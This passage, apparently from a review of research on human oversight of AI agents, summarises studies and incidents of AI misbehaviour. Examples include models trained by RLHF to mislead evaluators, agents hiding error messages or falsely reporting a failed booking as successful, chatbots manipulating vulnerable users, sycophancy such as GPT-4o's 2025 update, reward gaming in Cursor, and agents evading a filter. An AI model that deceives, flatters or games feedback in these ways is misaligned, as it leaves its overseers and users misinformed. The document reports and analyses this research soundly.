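Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small language models on two tasks, which were choosing between two answers to a question about a long passage and arguing for the choice, and writing a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. The researchers paid the evaluators more for correct judgements.

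For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences from a public website. They rewarded the programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers that people approved, before → after |
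|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After Wen and colleagues trained the models, people approved the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they had not become lazier. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed every test the evaluator tried. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

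The experiment has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in its code that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models had not received the passages at all. Because the agent could not learn to answer correctly and the reward models could not identify correct answers, training could improve little except how correct the answers sounded.

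Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, whereas in the original setup it had fallen. The cuts therefore explain why the agent failed to learn, but the older model or another detail of the original setup must have contributed to the fall in accuracy. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, the training with the task-specific reward, or the full programming experiment. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment had also been cut off.

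Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators cannot read everything either. That is true of evaluators, but developers would normally make sure that the agent itself could read the passage. The experiment is useful evidence that an agent learns to persuade when training cannot reward being right, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect.

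### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

More time does not help an evaluator who cannot see the relevant facts. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the agent knows everything that happened, while the evaluator sees a partial record, guesses at the rest, and rates the agent on that guess. Standard RLHF then rewards the agent for how good its work looks from the record.

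In one of their examples, an agent is installing software and can suppress error messages. If the log is empty, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose skipping is worth 0, a failure with a visible message −3 and a hidden failure −4. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure will value it at −0.4. This is much higher than the −3 for a visible failure, so the agent learns to hide its failures. It would learn to leave the error messages visible only if the evaluator put the chance above 75%.

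Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. An evaluator who is too suspicious can cause a different problem, *overjustification*, in which the agent wastes effort proving that it did the work. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work instead of discussing what to do next. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always leave the same record, an agent that gets the best possible ratings without doing the best possible work must show at least one of these faults, compared with an agent that does the best possible work.

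In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced similar behaviour in a language model by training it on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the agent's booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure, and they tended to give bad ratings when the agent admitted it. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.

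In another task, language models played users who asked a chatbot for support with problems such as drug use, and some gave good ratings when it encouraged the harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the harm. The researchers wrote gullibility into the descriptions of the vulnerable users. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to exploit this weakness during training, but it doesn't measure how many real users have it.

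### Sycophancy

The best-documented effect of evaluators' limits is *sycophancy*, the tendency of a language model to affirm what a user believes or has done when the facts or good judgement point the other way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes it worse. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, and

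new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(training pressure × reward gap)

The reward gap is how much higher the agreeing answers score. Training pressure is how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model.

Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5 under the usual noisy-choice model. A model that originally agreed 30% of the time will agree 41% of the time at an optimisation pressure of 1 and 76% at a pressure of 4, so a fairly mild preference among raters becomes the model's usual behaviour. A model that almost never agreed initially changes much less. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every setup they tried.

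Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were made at the same time, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

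People also failed to stop the update before release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. The company had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

Users like sycophantic answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models, most of them now old, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a more critical model. Those who used the sycophantic model were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments,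 people nevertheless rated sycophantic answers as better and placed more trust in the models that gave them.

This is a harder problem than inattention, because these participants had read the answers and a reward model trained on their ratings would correctly predict what they liked. If the parent complains about a colleague and the assistant agrees that the colleague is impossible, the parent may read the reply carefully, give it a thumbs-up, and then be less able to judge whether the advice was good.

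### Does weak oversight train weaker oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues propose a "potential" loop among these effects. Tired or detached overseers approve plans quickly if the explanation reads well. Developers count the approvals as successes and train on them. The agent learns to produce confident summaries and simplified, easily skimmed plans, which make its overseers even less careful. This can happen without any developer intending it. The evidence is stronger for some links in the loop than for others.

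| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Overseers approve bad actions | Shown in experiments, though much of the failure is present from the start and not a result of fatigue |
| Developers train on users' responses | OpenAI and Cursor have done so, but neither describes training on answers to permission prompts |
| Training on approval makes agents more agreeable or persuasive | Well supported for agreement; disputed for persuasion |
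| Agreeable or persuasive output weakens people's judgement | Shown for personal conflicts; untested for an agent's plans and summaries |
| Weaker judgement produces worse training data, and the cycle repeats | Conjecture |

Cursor's experience shows that agents exploit flaws in feedback from real use, though not always as Mitchell and colleagues expect. Its developers had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Users then had more interruptions and fewer changes to skim.

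Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for an agent to get away with cheating, because they are trying to get something done and will object when the agent fails them. This should work for failures that users notice, but it offers no protection against a false booking report they believe or flattery they enjoy. Cursor found the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring how often the agent edited code.

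To test the loop directly, researchers could train two copies of an agent, one on approvals from rested reviewers and the other on approvals from reviewers at the end of a long session. Fresh reviewers would then check work from both copies, with the same errors planted in each. If they missed more errors in the second copy's work, training on tired reviewers' approvals would have made the agent's work harder to check.

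### Better training signals

Developers can leave out human ratings where a computer can check the answer, as it can for mathematical proofs and many programs. Wen and colleagues' models improved when training rewarded true correctness. But the reward that taught their other models to write misleading programs was also automatic. It consisted of two easy tests, chosen to imitate what a hurried person would check, so it missed the same errors that person would miss. Automatic checks also don't help with most of what the parent values, such as whether a message to a client was tactful.

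AI systems can also do some of the evaluating. If a reviewer catches 89% of bad actions, as Anthropic's automated check did with dangerous commands, and never blocks a good one, its approval raises a 90% belief that an action is good to almost 99%. But an agent might learn to get past a check that is part of its own training. Williams and colleagues used language models to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour in some settings, but in others the agent learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. Adding ordinary safety training had little effect on the behaviour but improved the agent's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

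Developers can also correct for evaluators' errors if they know what those errors are. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty does not remove the sycophancy a model already has. For the agent to keep agreeing with users who are right, someone also has to know which beliefs are false.

Lang and colleagues tried this approach for evaluators with partial information. They gave the training method an exact account of what a simulated evaluator would believe on seeing each log. It found the best behaviour in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed, although the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. Statistical methods cannot fix the remaining failure. If two events leave identical records, a developer can learn from ratings only the average value the evaluator puts on them, however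 well the developer understands the evaluator, so somebody has to look at what really happened at least some of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many ratings based on partial records, which are easy to collect, with a few based on the whole story, which are harder to obtain.

Mitchell and colleagues similarly accept training on people's preferences only if developers check approvals against an independent measure of the quality of the oversight. For example, developers can plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many a reviewer catches. If they find that a reviewer misses 86.4% of the errors, they can give that person's approvals little weight.

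Nobody can plant errors about the parent's values without already knowing them. The closest equivalent may be to review a few past weeks with the parent on a quiet evening and ask which of their approvals they would give again. The review would show them which meetings were moved, what messages the assistant sent and what it left out of its summaries.

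## Explanations, questions and shared understanding

Reviewing past weeks would show the parent what the assistant did, but not always what it had assumed. If the assistant kept Fridays light because it wrongly thought the parent liked long weekends, the calendar alone would not show the mistake. An agent can reveal such assumptions by explaining its plans or asking questions, but both take time from someone who may already be too busy to check the agent's work.

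Team members have a *shared mental model* when they have compatible understandings of the task, the goals and each other. The knowledge and assumptions they share, called *common ground*, help them build one. A parent and a human secretary who both remember last month's missed concert have common ground, so the secretary understands the instruction "not like last time". If they also have a shared mental model, each knows without asking which of them will ring the school.

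Walsh (2023), in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, tested whether shared mental models helped people who used an AI aid to make decisions based on maps. The groups differed in what the person knew about the AI and what information the AI had about how the person made decisions. Teams did better when each side had a model of the other. When only one side did, the effects were mixed, although people looked up less information when the AI had a model of them.

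A person and an agent can have compatible understandings of a problem without having identical ones. An assistant that adopts the parent's mistaken belief about a client's time zone cannot help catch the mistake. Jain and Khurana (2026) argue in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* that an agent should keep its own hypotheses and, when they conflict with the person's, raise the disagreement and present its evidence.

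### What an agent should show

In 2014 the U.S. Army Research Laboratory published a proposal by Jessie Chen and colleagues for what an agent should show its operator. Their *situation awareness-based agent transparency* (SAT) model follows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The agent shows its goals and current actions so that the operator can perceive what it is doing, its reasoning so that they can understand why, and its predictions so that they can anticipate what will happen.

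Suppose the assistant's note about the client call read, "I moved the call to Wednesday at five to free Thursday afternoon. This was the first slot you both had open. I expect the client to answer at the office." The last sentence might remind the parent that the office closes at half past four.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, reviewed their own research programme and concluded that their agent transparency model helps people and agents reach a shared understanding and helps people trust agents appropriately. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), an outside review, also reports that transparency improved performance and trust in simulations, but that under some conditions it increased operators' workload and slowed their decisions. The original model covered only what the operator knows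 about the agent. According to *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023), Chen's group later extended it to information flowing both ways.

### Explaining only the differences

An agent can save a person's attention by leaving out what they already know. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected that AI systems usually justified a plan in terms of their own model of the task, and called this kind of explanation a "soliloquy". A person with a different model may follow every step and still think the plan is wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues proposed *model reconciliation*, in which the agent explains a plan by pointing out where its model differs from the person's.

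Call the agent's model A and the person's model H. The agent has a plan that is the best one in A but not in H. An explanation is a set of changes to H that satisfies

cost of the plan in the changed H = lowest cost of any plan in the changed H

Once the person accepts the changes, the agent's plan is the best one by their own judgment. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes how the original method finds the changes by searching the models between H and A until it reaches one in which the plan is best.

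Suppose the parent expects to meet a client on Thursday, and the assistant proposes Tuesday. The parent doesn't know that the client is away from Wednesday onward, that Monday's team call is off, that the client is busy all Monday, or that the meeting room has moved upstairs. The shortest explanation is "the client is away from Wednesday onward", because the parent, who still thinks the team call fills Monday, will then agree that Tuesday is best.

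That agreement may not last, because Monday will look better than Tuesday once the parent hears that the team call is off. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) distinguishes explanations that are only complete from ones that are also *monotonic*, meaning that nothing else the agent knows could overturn the person's agreement. To give a monotonic explanation here, the assistant would have to add that the client is busy on Monday. The extra sentence avoids an argument later. Neither explanation has to mention the meeting room.

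The method assumes that the agent knows what the person believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic, since nobody wants to describe their entire view of the world to a household robot. It instead uses a language model to predict from the person's question how their beliefs differ from the robot's. The method also assumes that people are perfectly rational. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges this assumption but notes that studies have still found the explanations useful in many situations.

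Another problem is that these explanations move the person's model towards the agent's. That is fine if the assistant is right about the client's travel, but if the two models differ because the assistant has misjudged what the parent cares about, the assistant's model should change instead.

### An experiment in both directions

Yuan, Gao and colleagues built a system in which both the human and the robots could change, and tested it on 135 people (*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, 2022). Each participant commanded three simulated robot scouts that had to find a safe path across a map of 400 squares. On the way, the scouts could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect resources. The researchers gave each participant a set of priorities among these four goals, as percentages adding up to 100. The scouts had to infer these priorities.

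In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the participant accepted or rejected each one. The scouts then updated their estimate of the priorities and moved. They assumed that participants chose their feedback partly to teach the scouts, as in the pedagogic models described earlier.

The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to each of three groups. The scouts learned the same way in all three, and only the explanations differed. The researchers measured the result with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two rankings one pair of goals at a time. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none.

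| Group | What participants saw | Correlation between scouts' estimate and true priorities | Share of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | The route | about 0.2 | 60% |
| Brief explanation | The route and its main benefit, such as saving time | about 0.4 | 70% |
| Full explanation | Also what the route would sacrifice, and how the scouts' estimate of the priorities was changing | about 0.5 | 75% |

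Both kinds of explanation helped the scouts learn, and the advantage appeared within the first quarter of the game. Since the learning method was the same, the improvement must have come from better feedback. A participant who knows that a route is meant to save time can compare that aim with their own priorities without working out where the route leads.

The difference between brief and full explanations was not statistically significant. But in the second half of the game, participants with full explanations estimated the scouts' current priorities better than both other groups. Participants who saw only proposals were no better at this by the end than at the start.

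Yuan and colleagues offer two possible reasons why people who understood the scouts better did not teach them better. Participants may have used up their attention on the map and the three scouts' messages and had none left to turn the extra detail into better feedback. Or the feedback may have been too coarse. Participants could only accept or reject each of three proposals, which allowed eight possible responses per round, and they could often find the best one with a rough idea of what the scouts believed. A follow-up could test which reason is right by letting people add a comment such as "too slow". If full explanations then improved the scouts' learning, coarse feedback was probably the problem.

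The experiment is the clearest evidence that explanations can improve what an agent learns as well as what a person understands. But participants read their priorities off a chart, while the parent has no chart and may discover what matters only on seeing the assistant's proposal. Even with full explanations, the scouts still had about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, which is a lot when there are only four goals.

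### Whether matched values make a better team

Yuan and colleagues did not test whether better-aligned scouts did a better job. They asked about trust but found no significant difference between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination in the end.

Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, measured both trust and performance. In their study, 54 students searched a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, a robot adviser recommended either sending in an armoured robot, which took about 15 seconds, or going in unprotected, which was faster but could reduce the participant's health. People differ in how they weigh health against time, so the right advice depended on the person.

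Each participant worked with three versions of the adviser. One assumed that the person shared its values. Another learned the person's values to predict how they would respond, but kept giving advice based on its own. The third learned the person's values and adopted them. In one experiment, with 24 people, learning started with no information about what people tend to value:

| Average result | Assumes shared values | Learns but keeps its own | Adopts the person's |
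|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance, by the person's own priorities | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

People trusted the adapting adviser more, followed it more often and found the work easier. They also thought they had performed better, but the difference in actual performance was not statistically significant. With only 24 participants and large differences between them, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

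In the other experiment, with 30 people, learning started from an estimate based on earlier participants. Trust was almost the same for all three advisers, at 0.71 to 0.73, and higher than for the adapting adviser in the table. A good guess about what most people want may therefore work as well as learning from each person, at least among students at one university. People said they were less willing to rely on the adapting adviser than on the one that learned nothing. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adapting adviser's small adjustments made it seem unpredictable.

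In simulations of the same task, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) found that mismatched values reduced trust mainly when threats were common. Trust could also be low when values matched, as when the adviser and the simulated person both cared most about avoiding injury. The adviser planned for possible threats, but the simulated person judged its advice by the outcome, so the advice seemed a waste of time whenever a protected site turned out to have no threat.

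Trust therefore seems a poor measure of value alignment. The scouts in Yuan and colleagues' study got better at learning people's priorities but did not gain trust. People did come to trust Bhat and Shi's adviser, but results did not clearly improve.

### When a question is worth asking

If the agent can't tell what someone wants, it can ask. The usual rule comes from decision theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state it as

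net value of a question = expected payoff after hearing the answer − expected payoff of acting now − cost of asking

and the agent should ask only if the result is positive.

Suppose the assistant is booking the parent's lunch with a client and is 70% sure the parent wants somewhere near the office. The right place is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth nothing. Booking now is worth 7 on average and booking after an answer is worth 10, so the answer adds 3, and the assistant should ask unless the interruption takes away at least that much. At 95% confidence, the answer adds only 0.5, and the assistant should probably just book. But if the lunch could save a contract and the right place is worth 100, the answer adds 5 even at 95% confidence.

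An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold will get some of these cases wrong, because it ignores what is at stake. It may also ask about things that make no difference. For example, the assistant may not know what the parent likes for dessert, but if every restaurant on its list has a long menu, the answer would not change which one it picks.

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these quantities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the competing confidence thresholds separately for each task.

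An agent can sometimes learn what a user wants by acting, since a wrong guess prompts a correction. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account. When simulated users could easily correct an answer, its agent asked fewer questions. In a separate test on household tasks such as making breakfast, where the agent had to ask before acting, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked did about 6 points worse than the new method, so choosing the right questions seems to matter more than asking a lot of them.

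General-purpose reasoning did not produce the same judgement. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models asked fewer questions when they had more time to reason, apparently because they used the time to improve their answer to the question as they understood it. This fits the earlier finding that models often fail to notice what is missing from an instruction, and no formula will prompt an agent to ask about a possibility it hasn't considered.

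The calculation becomes harder when several agents rely on the same person for answers. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search old records for a missing detail, ask the person, or work on other parts of the task. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the detail is in the records, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% for the second search if the first fails, and to 14% for the third if both fail.

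In this model, an agent must consider more than its own uncertainty when deciding when to ask a question. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the answer can arrive while it works. But its question may delay another agent that has no other work. Wang and colleagues devised a rule that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, the rule's combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions was on average 18% to 31% lower than those of three standard rules.

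These results on clarifying questions all come from simulations in which the researchers set the penalty for an interruption. How much an interruption disrupts a real person varies from minute to minute. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older experiments in which the harm an interruption did to people's work depended on when it came. A question that barely disturbs the parent on the train may be very unwelcome during a client meeting.

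### Asking about what the person overlooked

People can also leave things out while showing a robot what to do. In an example from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), someone guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. They always keep the cup upright, but its distance from a laptop varies. The demonstrations alone can't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or had too much else to think about.

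Merker and colleagues adapt the noisy-choice model by giving each feature of the task its own β, so the model can treat a person as very reliable about keeping a cup upright but nearly random about its distance to a laptop. The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them, and uses a language model to discard those that are probably irrelevant. It then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. In simulation and on a real robot arm, this recovered people's preferences better than asking at random or just collecting more demonstrations.

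Giving more demonstrations is hard for someone who has already struggled to think of everything at once. A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), shifts more of the work to the robot. The robot shows the person two movements that differ mainly in the uncertain feature, tells them what to look at, and asks which they prefer. In simulation, these targeted questions improved on a standard method by up to 30.8%, with the largest gains when there were few questions. In a user study, targeted questions and explanations each helped, and each made the other more effective.

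This is a good use of a person's attention, but someone who has just been told to think about the laptop may give it more weight than they normally would. The robot also needs a starting list of features that might matter, and it can't ask about anything missing from that list.

### When explanations persuade without informing

The main objection to explanations is that they may lead people to accept more of an agent's proposals without helping them judge whether those proposals are good. Researchers call the result *overreliance*, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect output from an AI system or handing it decisions it should not make.

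*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that supports the objection. People saw an AI's predictions, some with explanations that a language model wrote to be more or less persuasive. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, but did not make their decisions meaningfully more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive.

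Higher accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right, and an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong answers. They then accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy rises even though they catch fewer of its errors.

Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw explanations from a language model got 72.5%. The second group accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its errors, which was less than half but more than in any other group.

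The tasks may explain much of the difference between these experiments. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. When an AI predicts something about the world, a reader can often judge the explanation only by how plausible it sounds. By this reasoning, "the client is away from Wednesday" is a useful explanation if the parent can click through to the client's email, while "this slot suits everyone best" is not useful because it gives the parent nothing to check.

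*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes another response, a family of methods that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves. A system might ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, or present evidence for and against each option without recommending one. These methods should make it harder to follow the AI by default, but they take more effort, so they make sense only for a few important decisions.

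An explanation also has to give the real reason for a proposal, and the reasoning a model states is not always its real reasoning. Mirsky and colleagues argue that people should be able to identify an agent's assumptions, challenge them and see how the conclusion changes. For example, the assistant could write, "I kept Friday light because you like long weekends", and let the parent strike out the reason. If the plan then changes, the parent has corrected a mistake about their preferences. If the plan stays the same, the assistant either had other reasons or did not give its real one, and the parent knows to ask.

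## Dividing authority and rationing attention

Besides having an agent explain itself and ask questions, designers can change which decisions reach the person by deciding in advance what the agent may do alone and when it must stop.

### Three ways to divide a small task

Suppose the parent is on a delayed train and may be late for a two o'clock meeting with three colleagues. Somebody has to decide whether to hold the meeting without the parent or move it to tomorrow.

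A scale of *levels of automation* is one way to describe who decides. The best-known version, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, has ten levels. At level 1 the assistant offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, such as tomorrow at ten. At level 5 it moves the meeting if the parent approves, and at level 6 it moves the meeting unless the parent objects within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then tells the parent, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the parent. If the train is in a tunnel and the parent can't reply, the meeting stays in place at level 5 but moves at level 6.

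Mirsky and colleagues note that authority can also differ between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The assistant could track the train and estimate its arrival without help, leave the choice to the parent, and then send the messages itself. A single number for the whole arrangement would not show these differences.

A fixed level also leaves the assistant with no fallback if the parent doesn't reply. With *adjustable autonomy*, an agent hands decisions to people or takes them back as the situation changes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) studied almost exactly this task in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Their system, Electric Elves, helped a research group at the University of Southern California for more than six months in the days of Palm handheld organisers. Each researcher had an agent called Friday that rescheduled meetings,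 ordered meals and volunteered its user for presentations. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time.

Earlier systems chose once between acting alone and asking a person, then stuck to that choice. When Scerri and colleagues tried this in their office, it failed badly. An agent that waits for a user who doesn't respond keeps everyone else waiting too. The researchers replaced the single choice with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of handovers that can include steps to gain more time for a decision.

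Suppose the right decision about the meeting is worth 10 and a wrong or late one is worth nothing. The assistant alone would be right 70% of the time. The parent would always be right but has only a 50% chance of answering before two. Telling the colleagues to start fifteen minutes late costs 1 in inconvenience and gives the parent another 50% chance to answer. The average results are:

- ask and wait: 0.5 × 10 = 5
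- decide without asking: 0.7 × 10 = 7
- ask, then decide if there is no answer: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5
- ask, delay the start, ask again, then decide: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (8.5 − 1) = 8.75

If the penalty for the delay were 2 instead of 1, the last strategy would average 8.25, and the assistant should skip the delay. Friday made such comparisons with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of actions under uncertainty. The researchers found that an agent might act alone more often when the penalty for delay was very small or very large than when it was moderate. Users also wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid certain actions or reserve certain decisions for themselves, regardless of the calculation's result.

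Matthew Johnson and colleagues took a different starting point in *coactive design*, which they set out in full in 2014. The designer works through a task step by step and asks what each member of the team needs from the others. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) uses the method's distinction between *hard* dependence, where the task cannot succeed without another member's help, and *soft* dependence, where help only improves the result. The assistant's dependence on the parent is hard if only the parent knows whether the colleagues can manage alone. The parent's dependence on the assistant for the arrival time is soft, because the parent could guess it, though live train data would help.

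The designer then makes sure each side can get what it needs. The assistant might show the expected arrival time and what it will do at two o'clock, along with a button labeled "start without me". These features would be useful at almost any level of automation. But for an overseer with little attention, the transfer-of-control strategy probably matters most, because it is the only one of these approaches designed for people who don't answer.

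### Moral decisions under different divisions of authority

Dividing authority is harder when a decision involves values as well as facts. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) asked seven health professionals to triage simulated patients during a pandemic. Patients arrived quickly, and each had to go to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were not enough beds for everyone who needed one.

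The professionals first worked alone and then with three kinds of agent:

- An *adviser* recommended a placement and gave the patient's chances of survival, and the professional decided.
- A *divider* kept the straightforward patients and passed on the morally difficult ones, such as two patients who needed the last bed. The professional could change this division.
- An *autonomous* agent placed every patient, using rules based on the professional's answers to a questionnaire about values. The professional could watch and read explanations but not intervene.

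Most professionals preferred the adviser because they felt fully in control. But many changed their judgments when its advice contradicted them. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from ten people with no medical expertise, whom the researchers had asked to judge the same patients. So a person can have complete authority, and feel in control, while deferring to laypeople.

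With the divider, most professionals found it hard to keep an overview, because the agent could fill a bed that one of their own patients needed. Two of the professionals trusted the agent with its share of the patients and had more time for their own. With the autonomous agent, the professionals were uncomfortable and felt little responsibility for the outcome, even though it was applying their own answers. Hardly anyone had time to read the explanations. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients."

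These findings come from interviews with seven people, who all met the agents in the same order. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger experiment by the same research group. Twenty-one people without medical training worked with the three kinds of agent in random order, and a triage expert judged which placements complied with the ethical guidelines.

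Teams using the divider complied most often, followed by teams using the adviser. Teams using the autonomous agent did not comply significantly more often than people working alone. More patients also survived with the adviser or the divider. Yet participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the arrangements, so they seem not to have felt the clear difference in results.

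Participants broke some guidelines deliberately. They noticed that if they sent every eligible patient to intensive care, they would have no beds when sicker patients arrived. They therefore gave some severely ill but otherwise fit patients a ward bed, which broke the guideline for those patients but helped the team follow it for the patients as a group. An agent that applies a rule to one case at a time would miss this trade-off.

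The experiment also tested whether people's stated values predicted their choices. Participants said whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a bed, and their answers had no detectable relationship with the team's placements under any arrangement. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame the questionnaire, which asked about values in the abstract. The scoring may also be at fault, because it showed no relationship even for the autonomous agent, which was designed to follow those values. Medical need probably decided most placements and hid any effect of the social factors.

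In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) had 72 people do a simulated firefighting task with an agent that estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, kept the less sensitive ones and passed the rest to them. People trusted the agent's morality more, agreed with it more and had more control over it when it kept fewer decisions. When the agent explained the possible consequences, people took more decisions back, especially morally sensitive ones.

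Verhagen and colleagues compared trust, agreement and control, which do not show whether people decided better than the agent would have. In the interviews, professionals wanted to make as many decisions as possible even when they were already overloaded. People's preferences about what to decide are therefore a poor guide to how they should divide their attention.

### Escalation as spending

*Escalation* means that an agent, or the software around it, pauses an action to ask a person for a decision. Every escalation uses some attention that a later one may need. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan models a reviewer who is perfect up to a certain number of reviews and then gets worse:

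chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action never falls below 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance then drops to 50% by the 50th review and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent. Software had scored most of them for risk with the help of a language model. The system sends every action above a chosen score to a reviewer and lets the rest through. If it sends too few, dangerous actions go ahead without review, but if it sends too many, the reviewer stops paying attention.

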